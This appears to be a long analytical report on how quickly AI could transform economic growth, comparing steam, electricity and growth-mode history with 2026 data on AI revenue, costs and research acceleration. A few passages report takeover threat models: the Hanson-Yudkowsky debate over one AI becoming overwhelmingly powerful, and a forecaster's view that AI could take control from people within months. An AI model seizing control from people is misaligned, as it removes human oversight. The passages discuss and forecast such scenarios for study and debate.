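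AI could differ most from the electric motor in helping to redesign work around itself, because it can write software, draft procedures and train staff. Hanson's point about small sectors also stops applying if machines can do most mental work, because wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the worst obstacles are laws and institutions, which better technology can't remove. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. AI also wasn't yet doing all the adapting itself in 2025, when OpenAI was sending its own engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere fit AI into their work.

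### First use, regular use and output

People have been very quick to try generative AI, which produces text and images. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used it. Personal computers reached only 20% in three years, though a computer cost far more than a free chatbot. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, then took roughly another year to reach 200 million, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as a sharp slowdown. Doubling in a year is slow compared with those first two months but still fast, since at that rate the number of users would grow eightfold in three years.

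Regular use has been much lower. In August 2024, generative AI took up between 0.5 and 3.5% of American work hours. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

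Narayanan and Kapoor use that last figure as evidence of slow diffusion, but a later change weakens it. In 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to think, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically without users having to learn a new habit. Some barriers to using AI are evidently problems of product design, which a company can fix for all its customers at once. Other barriers, such as legal liability and office routines, won't disappear that way.

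The evidence on output is the weakest. If AI makes an hour of work a quarter more productive, the hours Americans spent using it in August 2024 would have raised US labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875%, or about 0.06 to 0.4% a year over two years. Steam added 0.02% a year or less for its first 60 years and 0.38% a year at its peak, so even the low estimate for AI is a faster start. But the AI figure is calculated from time saved, and some of that time may produce nothing of value, as when both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write more and neither gains.

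World growth hasn't sped up so far, and it would be surprising if it had, because an extra 0.4 percentage points of annual growth in the United States would add only about 0.1 points to world growth. Four years after Edison's first power station, nobody could have detected electricity's effect on productivity either, so the lack of a visible effect by 2026 fits both a slow spread and a fast one.

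The figures for regular use are more informative. Electric motors supplied under 5% of factory power about 16 years after factories first used them. Generative AI had reached 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours in less than two years. These shares measure different things, but on this comparison AI was years ahead of where electricity had been at the same age.

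## Whether the earlier cases can be used to forecast the pace of AI

Steam and electric motors took decades to change the economies that adopted them, and anyone who classes AI with them will expect decades again. Hanson classes AI with farming and industry instead, and gets a few years. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. History contains two or three transitions of the same kind, in which the growth rate jumped.
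2. The jumps were of similar size.
3. AI that could do most human work would bring another.
4. The AI transition would therefore take a few years at most.

Hanson is fairly tentative about the argument. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum that only fools would confidently expect every pattern to continue, but that it also seemed foolish to him to ignore the patterns we can see.

### How much two or three cases can tell us

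Farming and industry may not be two events of the same kind. The archaeological evidence doesn't settle whether farming multiplied the growth rate by 250, by 15 or by two, and the industrial rise may be the steep part of a long acceleration. Commenters on *Phase transitions and AGI*, an essay that uses the timing of past jumps to forecast AI, disagreed about whether industry was a separate phase in Britain. One thought it plainly was. Another gave figures in which British output grew by 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and then by 2% a year until the early twentieth century. Growth of 0.6% doubles an economy in about 115 years, while other farming societies needed more than 1,000. Some of the early growth may have been recovery from the Black Death, but if most of it was not, Britain had exceeded the usual farming growth rate long before it had steam engines. The first commenter conceded that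 the picture was less clear than it had seemed.

A commenter in the same discussion suggested a good test: generating ten artificial histories from Roodman's curve with its random shocks, then fitting a few exponentials to each. If the artificial histories look as stepped as the real one, the steps in the real one are no evidence of separate growth modes. The commenter expected the artificial histories to look this stepped.

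Even if Hanson's two jumps are real and he has measured them correctly, at 250-fold and 60-fold, two numbers are consistent with almost any rule for predicting the next one. If the factor is roughly constant, a natural guess for the next one is the geometric average, 122, and an economy that now doubles every 15 years would double every six weeks. If the factor shrinks in the same proportion each time, the next one is about 14, and the economy would double about once a year. If the two numbers are random draws from a wide range, the next could be almost anything.

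We can roughly estimate the range of possible values for the next doubling time by treating each speed-up as a random draw from a bell curve, on a scale where going from 10 to 100 counts the same as going from 100 to 1,000. We don't know the curve's centre or width, so we have to estimate both from the past cases. The standard formula for predicting the next draw then gives the ranges below, each of which has an 80% chance of containing the next doubling time if the assumptions hold.

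| Speed-ups used | Middle estimate of the next speed-up | Doubling time it implies | 80% range for the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming (250) and industry (60) | 122 | 6 weeks | 1 day to 5.5 years |
| The same, plus the rise of humans (148) | 130 | 6 weeks | 9 days to 7 months |
| Farming at 15 instead of 250, and industry (60) | 30 | 6 months | 5 days to 20 years |

Adding the rise of humans hardly changes the middle estimate, but it lowers the slow end of the range from 5.5 years to 7 months. This case is the most doubtful of the three, because the figure of 148 compares two different quantities, the growth rate of the foraging population and the earlier growth rate of animal brains. Hanson derived the brain figure from two trends over 550 million years. The mass of the largest animal doubled about every 70 million years, and brain size relative to body size doubled about every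 50 million. Together these make the largest brain double every 34 million years. It is hard to see why the ratio of that number to a population's doubling time should be evidence about economies.

The last row uses the smaller farming jump that results if most forager growth came after 50,000 BCE. Its range includes a doubling time of 20 years, which would mean no speed-up.

Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because Hanson chose the cases for having large jumps. He would have excluded a change that raised growth by half, or doubled it, so the sample gives very little evidence about how often a major technology produces a small jump.

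### Whether AI belongs with farming and industry

*Phase transitions and AGI* also draws a warning from physics. Aluminium gas cooled from 3,000 degrees above absolute zero to a tenth of a degree goes through three sudden changes. It condenses, then freezes, and close to absolute zero becomes a superconductor. Condensing and freezing both change the metal's density, but superconductivity changes how it carries electricity. A physicist who tracked density through the first two changes would be watching the wrong quantity for the third. AI could likewise be as large a change as farming even if its main effect is not a jump in the growth rate.

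Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for years over whether economic history is the right guide to the pace of AI. LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* dates their main exchange, on the blog Overcoming Bias, to late 2008. A live debate followed in 2011 and a book in 2013. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself so quickly that it overtakes everyone else.

Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that long-run trends were some guide to the future but not a strong one. They disagreed about what to reason from. Hanson relied on concepts that economists had already applied to many different events, while Yudkowsky wanted to ask what causes progress and what would happen if those causes changed.

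Yudkowsky thought the right forecasting method depends on the problem. Engineers can work out a moon rocket's path before launch because they understand every part of it. A student predicting when an essay will be finished does better to look at when the last few were finished, because plans are usually too optimistic. Forecasters call this the outside view. Yudkowsky thought neither method suited self-improving AI, because nobody understands the parts well enough and no past case is similar enough. He thought the best anyone could do was reason about causes and draw rough conclusions only where the arguments strongly favored one side.

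Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produce that trend, and their brains have run at the same speed throughout. If minds that thought a million times faster replaced the engineers, chips should improve faster. Yudkowsky was very confident of this but did not say how much faster. The same reasoning applies to Hanson's growth modes, because human brains ran the foraging, farming and industrial economies.

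Hanson's forecast depends on the series of growth modes continuing. When Yudkowsky asked him how surprised he would be if it didn't, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about whether one hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the probability below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. The question matters for the pace of a transition because an economy has to build and reorganise things in many places, while a single program could in principle change in days. Hanson's counterexample was the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team built early versions of tools that are now everywhere, including the mouse. The team was supposed to use its tools to build better ones, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation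 was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that human brains had taken over the world even though Engelbart hadn't. He attributed the difference to how much each improvement helped produce the next and how far early advantages piled up. Hanson didn't see why AI systems would have more of that kind of advantage than human teams with good tools.

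An outside view needs a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to forecast from. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complained that people choose the class to suit the answer. Hanson put AI with farming and industry, while another writer on the same site put it with prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Yudkowsky called this "reference class tennis" and said that if he had to play, he would put self-improving AI with the origin of life and the arrival of human design. The outside view works for students' predictions because researchers can collect hundreds of similar ones and see how each turned out. Hanson had four cases, and they differ from each other about as much as any of them differs from AI.

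Hanson replied that his case had never rested on that one projection. He thought the useful question was which concepts had a good record, and he wanted to see how well earlier forecasters had done when they reasoned from "intelligence" and "self-improvement".

Yudkowsky seems right on the narrow point about reference classes, since nothing in the history of farming can show that AI resembles farming. But his method produces no duration, so it can't replace the number he rejects. Forecasts based on causal reasoning can also get the first step wrong. Hanson expected that engineers would probably first reach machine intelligence by copying human brains into computers, in about two to six decades, while Yudkowsky thought hand-written designs were more likely. The leading systems of 2026 instead learned their abilities from enormous amounts of data.

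### A cause that could act again

Economists have a more definite causal account, which doesn't require AI to resemble farming in other ways. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the funder now called Coefficient Giving, starts from Kremer's loop, in which a larger population produces more ideas, and those ideas allow it to feed even more people. Davidson argues that this loop drove the acceleration of the past 10,000 years and then broke around 1880. From then on, families in the richest countries had fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer led to more inventors. If the loop caused the acceleration, growth should have stopped accelerating soon afterwards, and output per person in the leading countries has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year since 1900.

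AI could restore the feedback loop in which extra output leads to extra workers. If AI systems can do the work of people, including research, an economy can use its extra output to build more of them. By default, Davidson expects the old acceleration would then resume.

The exact condition concerns the inputs that an economy can accumulate, which means the ones it gets more of by spending output. Call the total of these inputs K, and suppose that output is proportional to K^r. If the economy reinvests a fixed share of its output, and we ignore wear and tear, K grows at a rate proportional to

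K^(r−1)

When r is above 1, doubling the inputs more than doubles output, which leaves more to reinvest per unit of K, so growth speeds up. When r is below 1, growth slows. Each economy in the table starts out growing at 3% a year.

| Returns to accumulable inputs (r) | Growth now | After K doubles | After K doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| 1.32 | 3% | 3.7% | 4.7% |

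The values 0.65 and 1.32 are rough estimates for an economy without AI workers and one with them. With wages at two thirds of income, buildings and machines contribute about one third to r. Research adds a further 0.32, going by an estimate from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that 1% more research effort eventually improves technology by 0.32%. That makes 0.65. If machines can also do the workers' jobs, the other two thirds counts as well, and r rises to 1.32. (This leaves out land and raw materials, which would lower both figures.)

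On this account, today's economy keeps growing only because of factors outside the feedback loop, chiefly a growing number of researchers. Davidson is about 75% confident that this kind of population growth ultimately explains the steady growth since 1900. The same theory predicts that economic growth will fade as the world's population levels off, unless AI takes over from human researchers. Davidson therefore concludes that both stagnation and explosive growth are plausible this century.

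Growth can meet the condition and still be slow. With r at 1.32, an economy growing at 3% a year would take about 94 years to reach 30% a year. A transition within a few years requires a high initial growth rate, which depends mostly on how cheap AI workers are. If an AI worker produces output worth its own cost in a year, and the economy spends a quarter of its output on building more, the number of AI workers grows by 25% a year from the beginning. If it takes five years to produce that much, the number grows by only 5% a year.

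Hanson's economic argument in IEEE Spectrum is largely about this starting speed. People take a couple of decades to raise and educate, while a factory can turn out machine workers as needed, which he thought could easily double or quadruple growth rates by itself. The cost of computing has also fallen much faster than the economy has grown, so a computer workforce would keep getting cheaper, and a faster-growing economy would spend more on improving computers. The argument requires only that machines can do most of the important mental work about as well as people. However, the cost of an AI worker can't be estimated from archaeology or economic history, because it depends on computers.

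Most economists haven't expected anything like this. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. But the experts were shown only twentieth-century growth rates, were given no information about advanced AI, and weren't asked about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely. On average, they rated their expertise in the subject at 6 out of 10.

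### What could hold growth back

Some tasks may resist automation and limit total output. Suppose AI does nine tenths of the tasks in an economy at almost no cost, but every product still needs a fixed amount of the remaining tenth. Once everyone has moved to those remaining tasks, output is ten times as high and can't rise further until people get better at them. The bottleneck limits how far output can rise, but it doesn't determine how fast it rises. A tenfold rise over 20 years is average growth of 12% a year, and over 50 years it is under 5%.

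Hanson replies by comparing tasks to a landscape and machines to a rising sea, with people working on the dry land. So far the water has crept up a slope, covering a few jobs at a time and usually raising the value of the jobs left. But if a wide plateau lies just above the waterline, a small further rise floods nearly all of it. Hanson expected such a plateau because a copied brain should be about as good as a human at almost everything. Systems trained on data are much more uneven, far ahead of most people at some tasks and well behind at others, so they may continue to take over tasks a few at a time.

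*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), from the Foundation for American Innovation, criticizes Davidson's study and a later one by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, concentrating on research and demand. On research, it argues that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues calculate that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time just to keep growth constant.

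Erdil and Besiroglu had already allowed for the growing difficulty of research, since the 0.32 comes from the same work by Bloom and colleagues and includes it. With that figure, growth accelerates as long as the other accumulable inputs contribute more than 0.68, and AI workers would raise their contribution well above that. The Foundation for American Innovation answers that the 0.32 describes human researchers in the past, and that it would probably fall towards zero as AI researchers multiplied, because an economy can't keep finding equally good ideas simply by adding researchers.

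Suppose the critics are right that research adds nothing in the end, and suppose land and materials keep r at 0.9. Growth would then slow down from the start. But if cheap AI workers had started it at 25% a year, it would still be about 12% a year after their numbers had grown a thousandfold. For the next few decades, how fast growth would start therefore matters more than whether it can keep accelerating, which is the question that takes up most of the literature.

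Another objection in the critique is that increasing returns in one business may not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria can put its profits into better ways of making pizza and grow faster and faster, but eventually people have had enough pizza and want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza don't improve hamburgers. Davidson considered a formal version of this argument by the economist Pietro Peretto, in which new firms spread research thinner and keep overall growth steady. The model has the odd implications that the number of firms must grow faster than the population and that a law against new firms would send output to infinity. Even so, it made Davidson slightly more inclined to expect steady growth.

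A further objection is that people can only want so much. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the television host Jay Leno owns far more cars than he has time to drive. As machines make goods cheap, spending moves to whatever still takes human time. Machines can already pour coffee, but baristas in Washington still earn over $17 an hour doing it. If that continues, the services people want from other people will take up a growing share of the economy, and those services can't grow at 30% a year.

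History partly supports the reply that people find new things to want. De Long estimates that about three quarters of spending now goes to kinds of goods that didn't exist in 1800. Even according to the critique, competition for status could keep measured output rising for a long time, though probably without making anyone better off. Demand also doesn't have to be endless to allow a fast transition, since a tenfold rise in income would still leave most of the world's people far poorer than Jay Leno.

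The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, made the demand question easier to check by asking what happens to spending on computing as it gets cheaper. If the price halves and people buy three times as much, spending rises by half, and computing takes up a growing share of the economy. Eventually most of the economy improves at the pace of computers. If they buy only one and a half times as much, spending falls by a quarter. Computing then becomes almost free, stops adding to growth, and leaves everything else much as it was. Growth stays at around 3% a year only if purchases rise just enough to keep spending roughly constant. Quiggin tentatively suggested that this might happen because most problems may eventually become like weather forecasting, where steady improvements take exponentially more computing.

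In 2005, demand seemed to be responding slightly more than was needed to keep the share constant. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, updated at the end of November, Quiggin (2026) applies the same test to AI. If highly intelligent agents are developed, AI could take over the economy. Otherwise, it could transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unaffected. Quiggin finds the narrower outcome slightly more plausible, citing evidence that spending on AI is levelling off as it gets cheaper, but says nobody can be sure.

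In 2005, one of Quiggin's readers noticed a problem with the test. How strongly demand responds depends on what computers can do. If they can take over nearly every job, people will buy vastly more computing, and the figure will jump. Today's spending therefore shows whether current systems are taking over the economy, but not whether better ones would.

Even the Foundation for American Innovation expects a sharp change of pace, but it doubts that growth of 30% a year could last. It expects AI to spread in waves that raise growth for a while, perhaps dramatically, before growth settles down again, and it thinks a faster rise would end sooner. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China sustained growth of about 10% a year while catching up. The critics reply that China started from a low base, and that a driver who survives going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds would not survive going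 from 60 to 600. They also doubt that present-day laws and institutions could cope with anything close to explosive growth.

### Forecasts that don't start from past jumps

Hanson believes that if AI starts another growth mode, the change would take only years. He bases this partly on the earlier switches, each of which took much less time than the economy had previously needed to double. In his preferred model, the switch to farming took about 1% of a forager doubling time, and the switch to industry took nearly half of a farming one. Applied to a doubling time of 15 years, those fractions give anything from two months to seven years. This range would be more convincing if people who had never looked at growth modes arrived at similar figures.

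*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought, suggests that a century of technological progress could happen in a decade or less. Their argument starts from the pace of AI itself. In early 2023 the best models did little better than guessing on difficult science questions, and by March 2025 they outscored experts with doctorates. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once AI can meaningfully replace human research labour, it would probably compress decades of scientific and technical development into years or even months.

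The forecast assumes that research labour is the main limit on technology. It covers inventions, so using it to predict economic growth requires a further assumption, that people put inventions to use as fast as they appear. A century of growth at 2% a year makes people about seven times richer. Fitting that into ten years would require growth of 22% a year, which is still below the usual threshold for explosive growth. If new technologies took as long to spread as the electric motor did, most of the century's inventions would still not be widely used when the decade ended.

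Demis Hassabis, who runs the AI company Google DeepMind, has offered the best-known comparison. *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) reports a Guardian interview in which he said he expected change ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution "and maybe 10 times faster". According to McDowell (2026), he repeated the comparison at Stanford in 2026 and said that in ten years people would look back and realise they had been standing in the foothills of the singularity.

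The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* quotes Hassabis on a podcast describing the change AGI would bring as "unfolding over a decade instead of a century". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match humans at almost any mental task. Hassabis saw a very good chance of it within five years, but thought it still needed several major advances, including the ability to keep learning, plan over long periods, remember more reliably and perform more consistently. His ten-year estimate therefore depends on a technology that did not yet exist.

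Hassabis has called the comparison a way of quantifying AGI, but he gives no calculation for it, and he leads a company that sells the technology. It also isn't clear what would be ten times bigger. British income per person rose about sixfold between 1840 and 1973. The same rise in a tenth of the time would require growth of about 15% a year. If the gain were also ten times as large, incomes would rise about 51-fold in 13 years, or 35% a year, which would count as explosive growth.

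"Ten times faster" is no more precise, because it depends on how long the Industrial Revolution took. A tenth of Clark's 50 years is five years, while a tenth of the 280 years it took coal to take over the energy supply of England and Wales is 28.

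## The speed of AI change measured up to late 2026

In the simpler of Hanson's models, a new growth mode starts out too small to affect total world growth. If one had already begun, world growth would therefore be one of the last figures to change, and the early sign would be a small sector growing much faster than the rest of the economy.

The following table is an illustration, not a forecast. A sector starts at 0.1% of GWP, and the rest of the economy grows 3% a year. In one case the sector triples every year. In the other it triples in the first year, and after that each year's growth rate is three quarters of the previous year's (200%, 150%, 112.5% and so on).

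| Year | Share of GWP at start, tripling | World growth that year | Share of GWP at start, fading | World growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 4.7% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 4 | 2.4% | 7.8% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 16% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 6 | 17% | 37% | 4.0% | 4.8% |

The sector that keeps tripling each year reaches half of GWP in about six and a half years, and growth becomes explosive in the sixth. If it only doubled each year, it would need about ten years, and at 50% a year about 18. The sector whose growth fades peaks at about 13% of GWP, and world growth peaks at 4.8%, lower than in the 1960s. If the slowdown is slightly gentler, with each year's growth rate at 85% of the last, the sector still reaches half of GWP in about 11 years.

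In the second year, the two cases differ by 0.2 percentage points of world growth. The IMF's figures for 2025 and 2026, 3.5% and a forecast 3.1%, differ by twice that for ordinary reasons. Official growth figures therefore can't yet show which path AI is on. (The illustration also assumes that the sector leaves the rest of the economy alone. A real AI sector would take work from other industries and need chips and electricity from them.)

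### Revenue

Revenue is the closest available measure of the AI sector's size. In Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so combined growth would have sped up even if neither company grew faster than before.

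Rates taken from short periods can be even more misleading. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* gives Anthropic's revenue growth as an annualised 8,400%, or 85-fold a year. A company that triples its revenue in three months is growing at about that rate. If a company with revenue of $20 billion a year kept growing that fast, its revenue would exceed world economic output within two years, so the rate must fall soon.

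OpenAI's revenue growth had apparently stalled by autumn. Fortune reported in December 2026, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months is too short to establish a trend, but the illustration shows why a lasting slowdown would matter so much.

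AI revenue was growing fast but was still too small to have much effect on world economic growth. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasting, put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. World output is over $100 trillion a year. Even if all of the two companies' revenue had been new output added in one year, it would have raised world growth by less than 0.1 percentage points. Not all of it is new output, since a firm that pays for AI instead of staff may produce no more than before.

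AI revenue is relevant to how long a transition takes when it is measured by the growth rate, because revenue indicates the size of the fast-growing sector. Revenue doesn't indicate how long an individual workplace takes to change or how evenly AI is spreading between countries.

### The price of a given ability

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

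A cost that falls 13-fold a year halves about every three months. By Crafts's figures, the annual cost of one horsepower of steam power took 40 years to halve.

The rate of decline varied widely around the average. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics. They fell fastest, at 75-fold a year, just after a model first reached a given score, and the rate had slowed to 4.7-fold two years later. The detailed data in *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) start in 2023, although rougher evidence suggests a similar pace since late 2021. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025), found a fall of only 5- to 10-fold a year. Thompson also pointed out that many of the best results came from models that cost more to run, so the price of the best available AI need not be falling.

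One reader of Roodman and Bye's summary noted that AI companies make large losses, so investors are paying part of the price. Another argued that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person to sign it off, and that these costs are probably falling much more slowly. The second objection matters more for the economy because employers pay for finished work, not test scores.

Quiggin's test asks whether people spend more on computing as it gets cheaper, and price and revenue figures allow a rough version of it. If prices fell 13-fold in 2025 while revenue grew 4.7-fold, customers bought about 60 times as much, and AI took up a growing share of the economy. The pattern looks different for OpenAI in the autumn. At the usual pace, its prices would have fallen by about a third in two months, so flat revenue would mean that customers used about 50% more. If that continued across the industry,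 AI would get very cheap without growing as a share of output. The comparison is crude because customers often switch to a better model when one comes out, instead of paying less for the old ability.

A falling price removes one obstacle to the spread of AI across the world, but not the laws, habits and unwritten knowledge that Narayanan and Kapoor consider harder to change. The rate at which the price falls therefore doesn't measure how long the transition takes.

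### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Research could speed up well before any of this reaches the wider economy. The most detailed outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on test results, computing, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

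The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are. The 1.4 figure is arguably the better measure of the pace of AI as a whole.

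METR's starting point was already fast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the original index had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Multiplying the two changes suggests that progress in 2026 was about 2.7 to 3.6 times as fast as in 2022 and 2023. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found no acceleration in one of the four measures it tried. That measure allows models only five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. Companies had not been training for those conditions, so some of the acceleration may be limited to the kinds of task they train models on. Index points also don't measure research or output, so gaining them twice as fast does not mean making discoveries twice as fast.

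METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it. It thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't check much of this because, according to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The technology writer Ben Lorica accepts these limits in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) but still considers the finding significant, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year.

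In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. On an S-shaped curve through those two points, the share would rise from 10% to 90% in seven or eight months. Electric motors took about 30 years to make the same rise in American factories.

That is the fastest figure in this report for change in one place, but also one of the weakest. It comes from two data points and relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which had to decide what counts as leading a piece of research. The curve also depends on the assumption that the remaining work is no harder for AI. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described early signs that this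 might change soon.

Other measures of AI's contribution vary just as much. Anthropic's engineers have reported merging eight times as many lines of code as before. METR (2026) calculated how much this would increase research output if programming had taken up half of a researcher's time. In a standard economic model, output is multiplied by 8 to the power of one half, or about 2.8. METR's other models also gave increases of more than twofold. But the calculation assumes that each new line is worth as much as an old one, which may not hold because AI systems tend to write a lot of code.

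Agents working alone made only small gains. In a July test, METR (2026) had them try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task from a public contest in which people had already cut the time to 86 seconds. METR estimated that human experts needed about $2,500 of labour for each further 1% improvement. It then estimated the budget above which people would be better value than the agents, which was between zero and $3,000. Two older models made no real progress and only chased random variation in the results. The best two made real improvements, but people became better value once spending passed roughly the cost of one further 1% improvement. METR thought its setup was wasteful, though a cheaper one would probably not have changed the result much. The test did not measure people working with AI, which is how most AI research happens.

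Even researchers with access to the same internal data disagree about when the acceleration became important. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed this threshold in July, which was not Anthropic's view at the time.

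### A sharp bend in OpenAI's training record

Companies first train a language model to predict a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of this loss for the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and proposed that developers use the loss to agree on limits. He argues that most of what AI systems can do comes from pretraining.

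Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the loss (lower is better) of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026. Since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

A forum user, gw (2026), offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it released a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, the bend is a delayed improvement followed by a few larger training runs that the company could by then afford. The underlying pace would be closer to the average for the whole period, about 0.04 a year, and the fall should slow once the backlog is gone.

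Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, and OpenAI admits that the test sample was small. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but agrees it is possible.

Loss also misses the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Anthropic's chief science officer raises the same problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which publishes the company's falling loss curve. AI therefore improved a great deal while loss barely changed, so the sudden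 fall in loss in 2026 doesn't mean that AI as a whole began improving seven times as fast. The loss record shows the pace of only one part of AI progress at one company, and it can't be converted into a transition length on any of the three measures.

### What people conclude from these figures

Jack Clark of Anthropic said in his IMF lecture on 17 October 2026 that the singularity had begun that year. He said that for half a century countries had employed ever more researchers while getting fewer ideas from each, and that AI could now reverse this. His examples included mathematical proofs, drugs designed largely by AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. These show that AI can do frontier research in several fields, but not how much faster those fields are moving. The only rate he gave was for software, an almost tenfold rise in the code written by Anthropic's researchers.

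METR's assessment led several forecasters to expect powerful AI sooner. Paul Christiano, who had argued that AI would become useful more smoothly than humans did, now expects very rapid progress and thinks AI systems could take control from people within 6 to 12 months. He wants developers to pause. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also shortened its forecasts sharply. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports both changes. Unlike the AI Futures Project, Mowshowitz puts the chance of an AI that can fully take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under one half, and he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation.

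Mowshowitz also warns that forecasters are timing different events, such as the first system with some ability, its first effect on the physical world, or the point after which people can no longer change the outcome. AI could take over research at one company long before the world economy grows faster, especially if the obstacles are factories, laws and customers. An AI takeover could also happen without any earlier rise in output, so predicting when it will happen is not the same as predicting when a new growth mode will begin.

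Quiggin takes nearly the opposite view. The subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) puts superhuman AI 20 years away, "like fusion power". The piece reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil, which described very fast progress in computing but very slow progress in most other things. For example, anyone could download shelves of books in minutes, but a printed book from the United States still took six weeks to reach him in Australia, as long as it would have taken to reach his great-grandfather.

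The early years of a new growth mode would look like a fast sector in a slow economy, so Quiggin's contrast is not by itself evidence against one. The pattern doesn't prove one either, because Quiggin described it in 2005 and world growth has not sped up in the two decades since. Since then, however, AI has begun to help produce its own successors, which makes METR's estimate more relevant to a possible transition than another fall in the price of computing.

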